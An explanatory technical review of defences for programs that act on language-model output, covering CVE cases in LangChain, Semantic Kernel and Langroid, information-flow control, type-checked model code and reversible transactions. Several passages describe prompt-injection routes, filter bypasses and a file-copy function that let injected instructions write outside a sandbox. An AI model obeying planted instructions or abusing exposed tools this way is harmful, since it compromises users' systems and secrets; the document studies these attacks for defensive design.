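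A model can give a practically unlimited number of text answers, but they can't do much harm if the program only displays them as plain text. The danger comes when another component treats the text as commands. OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, covers this mistake in *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*. The examples include passing a model's output to a function that runs code, building database queries from it, and showing it on a web page where the browser may run scripts it contains. OWASP advises programmers to treat the model "as any other user" and to validate its responses before they reach other functions.

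Another entry in the same list, "Excessive Agency", concerns the abilities a developer gives the system, such as calling functions. A program can have either problem without the other. It might offer the model only one harmless function but handle its argument badly, or it might validate every argument to a function the model should never have been able to call.

### Frameworks that ran or rebuilt model output

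Security databases list several cases of these mistakes in popular frameworks. The best known involve LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an entry in the main public catalogue of software flaws, concerns LLMMathChain, a LangChain component meant for arithmetic. Prompt injection could make it run any Python code through the `exec` function.

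Nightjar's `Exec` effect does the same by design. Its documentation warns programmers about this, which is an important difference, but supporters of isolation can fairly point out that the catalogue lists the same behaviour as a flaw in another product.

When a program runs model output as code by accident, the problem can be much harder to notice. Microsoft (2026) found such a flaw in its own framework, Semantic Kernel, and demonstrated it with a hotel-search program. The model supplied only a city name, but the framework inserted that name into a line of Python and evaluated the line, so a suitably worded "city" could run as code. A schema requiring the name to be text would not have blocked this, because the injected code was also text.

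Semantic Kernel had a filter that blocked a list of dangerous names, but Microsoft's researchers found a way around it. The repaired version relies mainly on an *allowlist*, which accepts only certain kinds of expression and certain functions. Microsoft's advice to programmers is broader: "Any tool parameter the model can influence must be treated as attacker-controlled input."

Filters of this kind have failed repeatedly in Langroid, another framework, in a component that evaluates expressions a model writes to query tables. NVD's *CVE-2026-25481*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a way around an earlier security fix for that component. The developers patched it, but in July Spain's national cybersecurity institute published INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54769* (2026), which describes another escape affecting the same component. Python offers so many ways to reach the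 same function that it is hard for a filter on the full language to block them all. This supports giving models a smaller language, a proposal Cheng and colleagues also mention.

Validating code can be dangerous if the validator runs it. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-9196* (2026), IBM's Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, ran model-written Python while validating it. The code might therefore have sent data over the network or changed files before the user could approve or reject it.

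Other flaws arose in *deserialisation*, the step that rebuilds objects from saved text. Isolated designs depend on this step, so these flaws are awkward for their supporters. LangChain marks its own objects in saved text with a reserved key. According to NVD's entry for *CVE-2025-68664*, its saving functions did not escape ordinary data containing the same key, so nothing marked that data as ordinary. When the program loaded the text again, it treated the data as a genuine LangChain object.

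OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), an advisory in a database of flaws in open-source packages, identifies certain fields in a model's response, which prompt injection can control, as the most common route for attacking LangChain through this flaw. If an application saved such a response and loaded it again, attackers could obtain secrets such as access keys for other services, or create objects that opened network connections. The model didn't need access to a live object. The advisory rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10. LangChain's developers fixed the escaping, limited loading to an allowlist of object types, and stopped secrets from loading by default.

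LangGraph, which saves the state of a running AI application so that it can resume later, had a related flaw. According to Debian's *CVE-2025-64439*, when invalid characters prevented the usual method of saving, the software switched to another format, and loading data in that format could run code. Docker's *CVE-2025-64439* explains that the fixed version no longer rebuilds custom objects saved in that format.

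A second flaw that Microsoft found in Semantic Kernel fits the "Excessive Agency" entry. The framework could run model-written code in an isolated cloud sandbox, and a helper function copied files from the sandbox to the computer running the main program. In one version of the framework, a developer had accidentally made this function available to the model. An attacker could then use prompt injection to choose where the file went, including a folder whose programs start automatically when someone signs in. The fix removed the function from the model's tools and restricted where it could copy files. The sandbox had worked as designed, but it gave little protection once the model could call a function that copied files out of it. Programmers who put Nightjar in a sandbox need to check for such functions too.

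These advisories show that attacks are possible, but not how often they succeed. They also show that developers can't rely on a framework's default settings for isolation. In most of these cases, ordinary code took text or data that a model could influence and gave it more authority than the programmer intended. A programmer can find and repair that fault in one place, whereas a system that gives the model direct access to program state grants the same authority by design.

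### Tracking where each value came from

Isolation is simplest when a program contains one prompt. An assistant that reads an email, looks up a contact and sends a reply has to pass the result of each step to the next, and those results can include text written by a stranger.

One safeguard is to have a model plan the steps before it sees any untrusted data. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of defences, describes a framework in which the planning model receives only the trusted user's instructions. The plan refers to third-party data through variables, so the model can specify where the data goes without reading it.

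*Information-flow control* adds a label to every value, and the labels follow the data through the program. In a simple version, each value is either trusted or untrusted, and a result is trusted only if everything used to compute it is trusted:

label(f(a, b)) = trusted, if label(a) and label(b) are both trusted; otherwise untrusted.

Each tool then has a policy. For example, `remove_paper` might require a trusted argument, while `show_text` accepts anything. Separate confidentiality labels record who may see a value, so the program can keep private data out of emails to outsiders.

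Suppose a user asks the extended citation program to read the abstract of paper 5 and record a citation to whichever paper that paper builds on. The planner, which receives only this request, could produce three steps.

1. `a = read_abstract(5)` fetches the abstract. Its author is a stranger, so `a` is untrusted.
2. `n = query_llm(a, "Which paper number does this build on?")` passes the abstract to another model, which has no tools and can return only a number. The result is also untrusted.
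3. `add_citation(5, n)` adds the citation, if the policy allows an untrusted number there.

A planted instruction in the abstract might make the reading model return 13 instead of 14. It can't make the program delete a paper, because the plan has no such step and the planner never reads the abstract. The programmer still has to choose a policy for the last step, such as accepting the number, refusing it, or showing it to the user for approval.

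*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents a system of this kind, FIDES, and tests two versions of its planner. The simpler planner passes variables from tool to tool but can't inspect them. It suits tasks such as forwarding the latest email to a colleague, where the steps don't depend on what the email contains. The full planner can also ask a separate model to extract information, as in the example above, or add a variable's contents to its own input.

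A planner sometimes has to read the contents directly. If the user says "Follow the instructions in the note from the office", the planner can't write a plan without reading the note. But once it has read untrusted text, that text may influence its next decisions, so the system has to treat them as untrusted too. FIDES can complete such a task only when the resulting plan doesn't break the policy. Labels can't separate the office's real request from an instruction that someone planted in the same note, because both have the same origin.

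A test of such a system has to measure usefulness as well as security, since a system that refused every request would be perfectly secure. The FIDES evaluation uses AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for assistants with tools. It measures security by pairing each user task with every planted instruction available in the same environment, and usefulness by counting the user tasks that the assistant completes. The survey also describes a more permissive form of information-flow control, which lets an assistant work with untrusted data and blocks only certain dangerous uses of it. This should allow more tasks to succeed, but the programmer has to identify the dangerous uses in advance.

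Newer work addresses attacks that span several requests. An assistant might save a stranger's text while answering one request and read it during another, after the program has lost track of where the text came from. *SPA* (2026) keeps the labels attached to saved results, so that later plans can use the results without showing their contents to the planner. It also requires a complete plan before any tool runs, including which steps depend on which data. To test this approach, the paper introduces AgentDojo-MQ, a version of the AgentDojo benchmark for these attacks. It reports that strong enforcement still involves a trade-off between security and usefulness.

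The citation program would need persistent labels for the same reason. Its graph persists between rounds of the loop, so if an untrusted number enters `edges[14]`, that set should still be labeled untrusted when the next request uses it.

Labels record where a value came from, and a trusted value can still be wrong. If the planner swaps the two numbers in `add_citation(5, 14)`, both are still trusted, so the call passes every policy.

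### The price of isolation

The most visible drawback is the connecting code. In Cheng and colleagues' benchmark, the longest hand-written program ran to 207 lines. Languages built for the purpose, such as Ballerina and APPL, remove part of the work. APPL, for example, can turn a Python function into a tool description for the model. The programmer still has to decide what data to copy out to the model and how to apply the model's output to the program.

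Sending back whole objects takes time and makes errors more likely. If a model wrote out each of the updated graph's 149 citations correctly with probability 0.999, and errors were independent, the chance of a perfect graph would be 0.999^149, or about 86%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, but even a tiny error rate can add up over many citations. Despite the copying, the isolated version of this program was faster, averaging 31.3 seconds compared with Nightjar's 77.2.

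A copy can also go out of date. If another part of the program adds a citation while the model is working, that citation disappears when the reply arrives and the program replaces the live graph with one based on the old copy. The citation program avoids this because it waits for the model before doing anything else. A busy web service would need a version number on the graph so that it could detect the conflict and try again.

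Some data is too large to copy into a model's *context window*, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. Singh and colleagues had to leave one model, Phi-4, out of their test on meeting transcripts because its window of about 16,000 tokens was too small. Larger windows help, but a national database with hundreds of millions of citations would still not fit. The programmer then has to choose an extract in advance, but for a question about indirect citations, nobody knows which papers matter before following the links.

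Other objects have no useful text form. A program can't write out an open network connection as text and have the model send it back. A model asked to create a new function can return the source code, but the program then has to run that code, with the same risks as in the LangChain and Semantic Kernel cases.

Programmers can avoid much of this burden by asking the model only for a short description of the change, such as the two paper numbers that `add_citation` needs. Ordinary code can then check that both papers exist before it edits the live set, and a reply that short leaves an attacker few options.

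But this works only for changes that the programmer has foreseen. An online shop whose customers only change addresses and quantities can manage with two operations. Users of the citation program may want to add a citation one day and remove every paper uncited since 2010 the next. Each new kind of request needs another operation, or a way to combine existing ones with conditions and loops. If the model combines operations this way, it is returning small programs, and the code that receives them has to check programs instead of values.

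## The case for checking model-written code before it runs

A compiler translates source code into a form the computer can run. In a *statically typed* language, it first works out the type of every expression and rejects code whose types don't fit together. Supporters of this third view argue that a model's code should go through the same check and can then work directly on the live program's variables.

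Zhao and colleagues at EPFL in Lausanne built LACUNA on this idea, using the programming language Scala 3. Model-written code has roughly the same access in LACUNA as in Nightjar. It can read and update local variables, edit objects, branch, loop, and call the program's functions. But Nightjar's `Exec` effect runs whatever text it receives, while LACUNA runs code only if the compiler has accepted all of it.

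### A gap for the model to fill

A programmer using LACUNA writes `agent[T](task)`, where `task` is an instruction in everyday language and `T` is the type of value the program needs at that point. For example, `agent[Int]("count the papers that nobody cites")` is a request for code that produces a whole number. When the program reaches such a call, five things happen.

1. LACUNA sends the model the task, the type, the surrounding source code with the gap marked, and a list of the available variables with their types.
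2. The model replies with a fragment of Scala code.
3. The compiler puts the fragment into the gap and checks it as if the programmer had typed it there. Every name must exist at that point, every function must receive arguments of the right types, and the final value must have type `T`.
4. If the fragment passes, it runs inside the live program, and its value takes the place of the call.
5. If it fails, none of it runs. LACUNA adds the compiler's error messages to the prompt and asks the model to try again.

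The programmer sets the maximum number of attempts. If they all fail, the call raises an exception containing the last error messages, and the surrounding program can catch it and do something else. An exception is the right outcome when the task is impossible, such as fetching a web page from a part of the program without network access. A variant called `agentSafe` returns either the value or the errors, so the program can handle the failure without an exception.

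Checking model-written code from within a running program is difficult because a compiled program normally no longer has the information the compiler used to check it. Zhao and colleagues added a phase to the Scala compiler that saves the variables, the expected type and the source text around each call. The running program can then run the same compiler, with the same settings, on the completed source. They tested this with about 400 hand-made combinations of program and fragment, some valid and some faulty, and the compiler correctly accepted or rejected all of them.

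On the citation graph, this check would catch the mistake if the model misspelled `edges`, called a function that doesn't exist, or tried to add the text "5" to a set of numbers. The model would get an error message, and the graph would stay unchanged.

### The balance example

The two-line account example from Zhao and colleagues shows why the timing matters. A variable called `balance` starts at 100. The task is to subtract 50 and return the new balance, and the expected type is `Int`, a whole number. The model writes two lines:

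```
balance -= 50
s"remaining: $balance"
```

The first line is correct. The second produces the text "remaining: 50" where the program needs a number.

If a system runs this code unchecked, the balance is already 50 when the error appears. The caller may assume the failed request changed nothing and try again. A correct second attempt would subtract another 50. LACUNA's compiler finds the text in the second line and rejects both lines, so the second attempt starts from 100.

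| | Unchecked code | LACUNA |
|---|---|---|
| Balance at the start | 100 | 100 |
| After the faulty attempt | 50 | 100 |
| After a correct second attempt | 0 | 50 |

### Scope as a list of permissions

The *scope* at a given line is the set of names that code on that line can use. In LACUNA, it also sets the model's permissions, so by default the fragment can use everything that hand-written code could use at the same place. In Nightjar, the programmer marks names one by one. To restrict access, a LACUNA programmer can move the `agent` call into a small function and pass in only the values the task requires. The fragment can then use those values and definitions shared by the whole file, but not the caller's local variables.

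Scope alone gives little protection if any code can open a file by calling a standard library function. The stronger version of LACUNA therefore makes files, networks and similar resources available only through capabilities. Scala's *capture checking*, an experimental feature, records in a value's type which capabilities the value can reach. If `f` is a file, a function that writes text to it has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where `{f}` shows that the function can reach the file. A function of type `String -> Unit`, with no braces, is *pure*. It can't reach any capabilities, so it can't write to a file or send anything over a network.

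These types also stop a fragment from keeping a permission for later. In one example, a block of code receives a capability called `io`, which lets it read files until the block ends. The compiler accepts the model's fragment when the task is to read a file and return its text, but rejects it when the task is to return a function that reads files, because that function would keep `io` after the block ends.

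*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that uses pure functions to protect secrets. TACIT puts the contents of confidential files into a container called `Classified`. The agent (a model that works through a task by using tools) can compute with the contents only by passing a pure function into the container, and the result stays inside. In this way, the agent can have a separate, trusted model summarise a contract that the agent itself never reads.

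They tested this on a software project containing invented secrets, which they tried to extract through planted instructions and direct requests from users. They ran each of two models through 131 trials with the container and 131 without it. No secret reached the agent's output in the trials with the container. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5, which was worse at refusing, leaked them in 11.

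Capture checking protects data less when the model has permission to edit it. If the prompt that answers questions receives a read-only graph, code that adds to `edges[21]` won't compile, even if the model follows the sentence planted in the abstract of paper 21. But a prompt that updates citations needs an editable graph, and capture checking then allows false citations as well as true ones. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the protection is only as tight as the scope the developer grants.

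Scala code can get around the checks in two ways. It can use *reflection* to find functions by name while it runs, and it can start a separate process outside the language. Zhao and colleagues recommend a compiler setting called safe mode, which forbids both, and TACIT always uses it. TACIT lets programmers approve particular outside commands, but Odersky and colleagues warn that the type system can't control what such a command does once it starts.

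### Results on long tasks

Zhao and colleagues first tried LACUNA on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard research questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. The model's code could search the collection and open documents. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, LACUNA answered 27.1% of the questions correctly, and the compiler rejected 8.6% of the fragments before they ran. Two-thirds of the questions needed no retry. Zhao and colleagues report no run without the check on these questions, so the 27.1% can't show whether they are right to conclude that the check doesn't reduce accuracy.

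Their second test, on τ²-bench, does include a baseline agent, which used the same models but called the tools directly. τ²-bench simulates customer-service conversations in which the agent has to look up and change records.

| Tasks solved | DeepSeek V4 Flash, direct tool calls | DeepSeek V4 Flash, LACUNA | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, direct tool calls | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, LACUNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
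| Retail | 80.9% | 58.8% | 52.6% | 43.9% |
| Airline | 75.5% | 70.0% | 56.0% | 38.0% |
| Telecom | 100.0% | 88.6% | 15.8% | 14.9% |
| Telecom workflow | 95.4% | 83.3% | 21.1% | 24.6% |
| All 392 tasks | 90.0% | 76.0% | 33.2% | 29.1% |

Zhao and colleagues describe the 76.0% as "on par with the baseline agent", but in their own table the baseline solved 90.0%, or about 55 more of the 392 tasks. They ran each task only once, so small differences may be noise, but a 14-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

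Part of the reason may be that the models had trouble writing Scala that the compiler would accept. It rejected 22.4% of DeepSeek's fragments on the retail tasks, causing about seven retries per task. It rejected 3.2% of Gemini's fragments on retail and 89% on telecom, where most of Gemini's turns made no progress. A rejected fragment is safe, but it doesn't solve the customer's problem.

The whole gap can't be attributed to the compiler, though, because LACUNA's model also had to write whole programs and keep the conversation in their variables. Odersky and colleagues ran the airline and retail parts of the same benchmark with TACIT, which keeps the agent's usual loop and checks only the Scala fragments the agent submits. Averaged over ten runs per task, all three of their models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher with checked Scala than with direct tool calls. At most 7.9% of the fragments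 needed a retry. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults to repair, TACIT solved 41.7% and the ordinary agent 43.3%. A strict compiler therefore doesn't have to make an agent much worse, and LACUNA's losses probably come more from turning so much of the conversation into code.

Compiling a fragment takes TACIT less than a second. The larger cost in time is the extra call to the model after each rejection.

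### Effects in Haskell

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, take a similar approach in Haskell, a language whose types record what code may do as well as what it returns. Their system, ELBA, has an `agent` function much like LACUNA's. If the expected type is `Int`, the model's code can calculate a whole number but can't read a file, change stored data or use the network. A hostile user might ask a calculator to delete the server's files and then work out a factorial. Code that did both would have the wrong type, so ELBA would reject it.

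When a task needs effects, the programmer defines a type that permits only certain operations. Zhou and colleagues describe an assistant that compiles bibliographies from DBLP, a database of computer-science papers. Its code can search the database, fetch a record and append a record to a file. The append operation accepts only values of type `Trusted Bib`, and only the fetch operation can create them, so the model can sort and filter records but can't invent one.

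The citation program could use this technique. If a lookup function were the only way to create a `PaperId`, the model could never cite a paper that isn't in the graph, though it could still swap two that are.

Some of ELBA's policies take effect only while the code runs. For example, the compiler can't determine whether a file path will lead outside a permitted folder, so ELBA checks the path when the code uses it. ELBA's labels for untrusted data, which come from an existing Haskell library, also take effect only at run time.

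In the security tests, strict policies improved safety but reduced usefulness. The four models in the study, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.4, resisted all 105 attacks in the Slack part of AgentDojo even without a policy, so a low rate of successful attacks on this benchmark is weak evidence that a defence works. (On AgentDojo, LACUNA had seven successful attacks out of 949 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one out of 949 with o4-mini.) Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case, in which a model carries out any planted instructions it reads.

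| Model | Attacks resisted, no policy | Attacks resisted, with policy | Tasks completed, no policy | Tasks completed, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 of 735 | 735 of 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 of 735 | 735 of 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 of 735 | 735 of 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 of 735 | 735 of 735 | 494 | 294 |

The policies stopped every attack, but they also blocked legitimate actions, so the agents completed 33% to 44% fewer tasks. That may be acceptable if a person can approve the blocked actions, but less so if the program runs unattended.

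### Restricted versions of Python

Two other systems keep Python but allow the model only part of it. Both use allowlists, unlike the filter that failed in Semantic Kernel.

*STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the bank Capital One. STELP turns the model's code into a *syntax tree*, a diagram of its structure, and rejects it if it contains a construct the programmer hasn't allowed. It then runs the code one statement at a time and checks each function call as it reaches it. In one of the paper's examples, the code calls a Wikipedia search and a function that adds to a database, and finally tries to open a network connection. STELP blocks the connection, but the earlier calls have already run. The balance example would go wrong in the same way, because STELP's check on the code's structure doesn't compare the code's result with the type the caller needs.

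In its main safety test, STELP blocked all 470 harmful samples and allowed 98.1% of 164 harmless ones. These figures probably overstate STELP's accuracy. The team limited the list of permissions to the minimum that the harmless samples needed, and made the harmful samples by adding dangerous code to the same programs. Some of the blocked samples, such as certain endless loops, also ran until a time limit stopped them. However, STELP is fast, with a median delay of 0.19 milliseconds.

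*QUASAR* (Mell, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checks more before anything runs. The model writes in a subset of Python that leaves out features such as classes, and a translator converts the code into a separate language. If the translation fails, the model receives the error and tries again, and the failed attempt has no side effects. The new language separates internal computation from *external calls*, and the code can affect things outside itself only through those calls. The live citation graph would be outside the code, so the model could change it only through functions like `add_citation`. This makes QUASAR closer to tool use than to shared program state.

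The restriction hardly affected accuracy. On questions about images, GPT-5 scored 71.8% with ordinary Python and 71.4% with the subset. On AgentDojo tasks, the scores were 64.5% with ordinary Python and 63.4% with the subset. Feeding translation errors back to the model raised the subset score to 67.7%.

QUASAR also makes it easier for a person to supervise the code. It runs as much internal computation as it can, collects the external calls that are ready, and asks the user to approve them together. This reduced interruptions by an average of 26% on both sets of tasks. If the user refuses a batch, the program stops, but calls from earlier batches have already run.

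The five systems compare as follows.

| System | Language | What it checks before running | What it leaves until the code runs | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACUNA | Scala | Names and types, with capabilities as an option | Failures such as a missing entry | 4 to 14 points fewer tasks solved |
| TACIT | Scala | Names, types and capabilities | Limits on folders, websites and commands | From 1.7 points lower to 3.7 higher |
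| ELBA | Haskell | Names, types and effects | Some file and data-label policies | 33–44% fewer tasks in simulated attacks |
| STELP | Python | Permitted constructs | Function permissions and time limits | Median delay of 0.19 ms |
| QUASAR | Part of Python | Whether the code translates | The user's approval of external calls | 0.4 to 1.1 points lower without retries |

### Correct types, wrong edits

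Suppose the model in the balance example writes `balance -= 500` and then returns `balance`. The code returns a whole number, so the compiler accepts it and the balance becomes −400. LACUNA retries only after a compiler error, so it doesn't retry here. On the citation graph, adding 14 to `edges[5]` has the same types as adding 5 to `edges[14]`, so the compiler can't catch a reversed edge either.

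The expected type also applies only to the value the fragment returns. A model could write `balance -= 500` followed by `50`, and the caller would receive the number it expected while the variable held −400. Many edits don't need to return anything, and the expected type doesn't protect against mistakes in those.

Zhao and colleagues suggest *refinement types* as a next step, which add a condition to a type, such as "a whole number that is at least zero". If the variable `balance` had that type, the compiler could reject a subtraction unless the code proved that enough money was left. But it would still accept an incorrect subtraction of 500 from a starting balance of 1,000, because the result is above zero.

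Mell and colleagues' QUASAR can handle uncertainty in the answers that the code gets from other models by carrying a set of plausible answers through the program instead of a single one. If a condition might be true or false, it follows both branches. With a target error rate of 10%, the sets missed the correct answer in 7.9% of image questions and 8.6% of AgentDojo tasks on average. But QUASAR had more than one possible answer left in 58% of the image questions and 84% of the AgentDojo tasks, so a program that must make one definite edit would often have to stop and ask.

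### When accepted code fails halfway

LACUNA's all-or-nothing rule covers code that the compiler rejects, but code that passes can still fail while it runs. For example, a fragment that removes paper 0 could have all its types correct and still stop partway because it looked up an entry that doesn't exist.

Type checking makes such failures less common because it catches misspelled names and wrong types before the program runs. It can't rule out a division by zero, a lost connection or a shortage of memory. TACIT turns these errors into ordinary values that the program can inspect. This prevents a crash, but restoring the data still requires an earlier version of it.

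Nested calls create another gap. A LACUNA fragment can contain further `agent` calls, and the model writes the code for each one only when the program reaches it. The compiler therefore checks each fragment as a whole, but not an operation that spans several fragments. For example, an outer fragment might subtract 50 from one account and then use a nested call to work out which account should receive the money. If the compiler rejects every attempt at the nested code, the call raises an exception after the subtraction but before any account has received the money.

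A programmer can avoid some of this by asking for a new object instead of an edit. In Haskell, the expected type could be a complete graph, which the model's code would compute from the old one without changing it. If the code failed halfway, the old graph would remain intact, as in the schema version of the citation program. Unlike in that version, the model wouldn't have to write out the citations, because its code would copy them. This works only for data inside the program, and can't undo outside effects such as a sent email.

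### Whether Python can offer the same guarantees

Python can run model-written code on live variables, as Nightjar shows, but it has no compiler to check the code's types first. Zhao and colleagues state that LACUNA's guarantees don't carry over to dynamically typed languages, which include Python.

Programmers can get some of this protection by adding type annotations to Python code and running a separate checker on each fragment before executing it. The checker would probably catch the text in the balance example, as long as the surrounding code had annotations too. But annotations are optional, and Python doesn't enforce them when the code runs, so a fragment that passes may still misbehave.

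Capabilities are harder to add, because ordinary Python code can access so much without permission. It helps to restrict the code to a subset of Python with its own interpreter, as STELP, QUASAR and CaMeL (an earlier defence that tracks untrusted data while the code runs) do. None of them checks a code fragment against the types of the running program around it.

Odersky and colleagues consider Scala 3 the only production-ready language that tracks capabilities in its types, although its capture checking is still experimental. They expect that adding such tracking to another mainstream language would take longer, and that a new language designed for agents would need heavy investment before people and models could use it well.

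A Python program can still use TACIT as an outside service by having its agent send Scala fragments to the TACIT server, which compiles and runs them. This setup protects files, network connections and any data that the server holds. It would not protect a citation graph in the Python program's own memory unless the programmer moved the graph to the server or wrote functions that let the Scala code change it.

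## The case for making every change reversible and recorded

A compiler can reject a whole faulty fragment before any of it runs, but it accepts code that files paper 5 under paper 13 instead of paper 14, because the types are correct. People who want every change to be reversible and recorded assume that some errors like this will get past any check. They therefore want someone to be able to see what the model changed, undo it if it was wrong, and find out afterwards how it came about.

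In 2024, when users mostly had to approve a model's code or proposed action before it ran, Patil and colleagues argued for running it first and checking the result afterwards. Their reasons were that code is hard to understand and that a result is often easier to judge than a plan, though for an audit report, checking the process may be better. Running first is reasonable only if the user can undo the action or live with the worst outcome. Their system, GoEX, therefore offers an undo where one exists and otherwise limits the damage through permissions, for example by letting the model read email but not send it. The GoEX paper describes the design but doesn't measure how well it works, so the evidence has to come from later systems.

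### Snapshot, copy, comparison and commit

The basic method comes from databases. Before the prompt runs, the program copies the citation graph and gives the model the copy. The original serves as the *snapshot*, the saved state to return to. When the model has finished, ordinary code compares the two graphs and lists every difference. If the differences are acceptable, the program *commits* them, or applies them to the live graph. Otherwise it discards the copy before any other part of the program has used the edit. Returning to an earlier state is called a *rollback*.

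For the request to make paper 5 cite paper 14, the list of changes should have one line, showing that 5 was added to `edges[14]`. If the model had also dropped paper 24 from that set, a second line would show it. An empty list after an update request is worth checking, and it would have revealed the missed edit in Cheng and colleagues' failed run.

In Python, `dict(graph.edges)` creates a new dictionary, but its entries are references to the same 22 sets, so a citation added through the copy also appears in the live graph. The program needs a *deep copy*, which also duplicates the sets. But a deep copy follows every reference, and it fails if one leads to something that can't be copied, such as an open network connection. When the program commits, it should apply the listed differences to the original objects, because assigning the copy to `graph` would leave existing references pointing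 to the old sets.

A wrong `break` is harder to reverse than a wrong change to data, because restoring the graph doesn't put the program back inside the loop. But a jump in Nightjar is a request to the handler, which could finish the comparison before carrying out the jump.

In databases, a *transaction* is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends the term to a model's whole task. Someone has to write the task's conditions, including its *invariants*, which must always hold, such as "every citation joins two existing papers". The task commits only if it meets the stated conditions and preserves every invariant. Otherwise the system has to undo the intermediate steps or make up for them.

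### Cheaper copies

Copying 148 citations takes no noticeable time, but copying a national database for every prompt would be slow. *Copy-on-write* avoids most of this copying. A new *branch*, or separate version, starts by sharing all its data with the original, and the system copies a piece only when something changes it. A branch of the citation graph that adds 5 to the set `edges[14]` would need one new set and could share the other 21.

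In *Fork, Explore, Commit*, Wang (2026) describes a system that provides branching for files. Creating a branch took less than 350 millionths of a second, however many files there were, and committing a small change took less than a millisecond. Several attempts at the same task can run in parallel branches, and the first to commit invalidates the rest. *Zeta-Lite* (2026) describes similar branching for tables, in a database small enough to run in a web browser. An agent can create a branch, insert rows, inspect the outcome, and then merge or drop the branch.

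Established databases seem less ready. *BranchBench* (2026) argues that agents need many branches in quick succession, because they try alternatives and keep the best. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports a test of this pattern on PostgreSQL, Neon and three other systems. None completed it, even at a modest size, and many took seconds or minutes to create branches. The test is demanding, though, and a program that creates only one branch per prompt might cope with a short delay.

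These systems branch files and databases, but not the objects in a running Python program. To use them, a programmer would have to keep the citation graph in one of these systems and load it from there, which would bring back some of the connecting code that shared program state removes.

### Compensating for what a snapshot can't restore

A snapshot can restore only data that the program controls. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) defines an effect as reversible if the system can use a recent snapshot to restore the earlier state without outside help. By this definition, sending an email and deleting a file from somebody else's server are both irreversible.

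A second action can sometimes compensate for the first, as a refund does for a payment. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains the classic version, the *saga*, which database researchers proposed in 1987. A saga splits a long transaction into smaller ones and pairs each with a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the latest. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. If the flight booking fails, the agent can cancel the hotel, perhaps for a fee, but it can't unsend the email.

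A careless compensating action can cause new damage. Paper 4 was already in the set `edges[13]`, so `edges[13].add(4)` changed nothing, and removing 4 to undo it would delete a genuine citation. Restoring a complete snapshot avoids this mistake but erases everyone else's later edits. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) argues that undoing one agent's work must not undo another's. It proposes recording every write under the identifier of the task that made it, so that the system can revert that task's writes alone.

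Someone also has to supply the compensating actions. GoEX first looks for one in a table and, if it finds none, asks the model to write it. Patil and colleagues admit that this gives no guarantee and accept that the model may be wrong once about a new kind of action, after which the table records whether the undo worked. For databases, GoEX can try the undo on a small stand-in database first, but the model writes the stand-in as well. SagaLLM, a system from 2025, uses prompts to find the inputs for its compensating actions, and *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* criticises this as open to hallucination. It seems safer for developers to write these actions in advance, or for the program to save old values automatically, because a model that misread an instruction could easily misread how to reverse it.

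### Measured recovery

Two systems from 2026 delay anything irreversible until the whole task has passed its checks. Atomix, by Mohammadi and colleagues, sorts effects into three classes.

| Class | Example | When the model requests it | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bufferable | Writing a local file | Atomix holds it back | Atomix discards it |
| Reversible | A refundable booking | Atomix carries it out | Atomix compensates for it |
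| Irreversible | An email | Atomix holds it back | Atomix never sends it |

One stress test of recovery ran GPT-4.1 on 30 customer-service tasks from τ-bench and gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing, far above any normal rate. A run counted as clean only if the task succeeded and left no stray or duplicate effects. A second test measured how often a cancelled or failed task still sent its message.

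| Method | Clean tasks | Messages wrongly sent |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 of 500 |
| Restart from a checkpoint | 53% | 200 of 500 |
| Compensate after a failure (saga) | 0–7% | 400 of 500 |
| Reserve first, then confirm | 0–7% | 0 of 500 |
| Lock, log and roll back | 0–7% | 0 of 500 |
| No protection | 0–7% | 500 of 500 |

Atomix beat restarting from a checkpoint by only one task in the first test, so the main difference between the two is in the messages. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote their own versions of the rival methods, which may not match the best commercial ones. Atomix also depends on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the message, Atomix wrongly sent 300 of 500. If a task ends with two irreversible actions, no system at this level can prevent the second from failing after the first has succeeded.

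*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies file changes to a shadow copy and holds messages in an outbox until the system has checked the whole task. The paper compares its rollback with Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of files, which GoEX uses to undo file changes. Each method had 15 trials, based on five scripted failures.

| Method | Median rollback time | Median differences left behind | Trials able to continue |
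|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git's simpler commands left behind untracked files. The most thorough method removed them but didn't restore changed file permissions, so Git can't be counted on to undo every change.

Cordon does much of its work before anything goes wrong, and the 4 milliseconds don't include that preparation. This is why the failed step, the rollback and the check that followed took 179 milliseconds in total, compared with 100 to 111 for Git. On 45 risky workflows, the average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds with it when the test approved every request, an increase of about 23%. When the test rejected the risky requests, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because tasks ended sooner. Success rates on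 ordinary benchmark tasks hardly changed.

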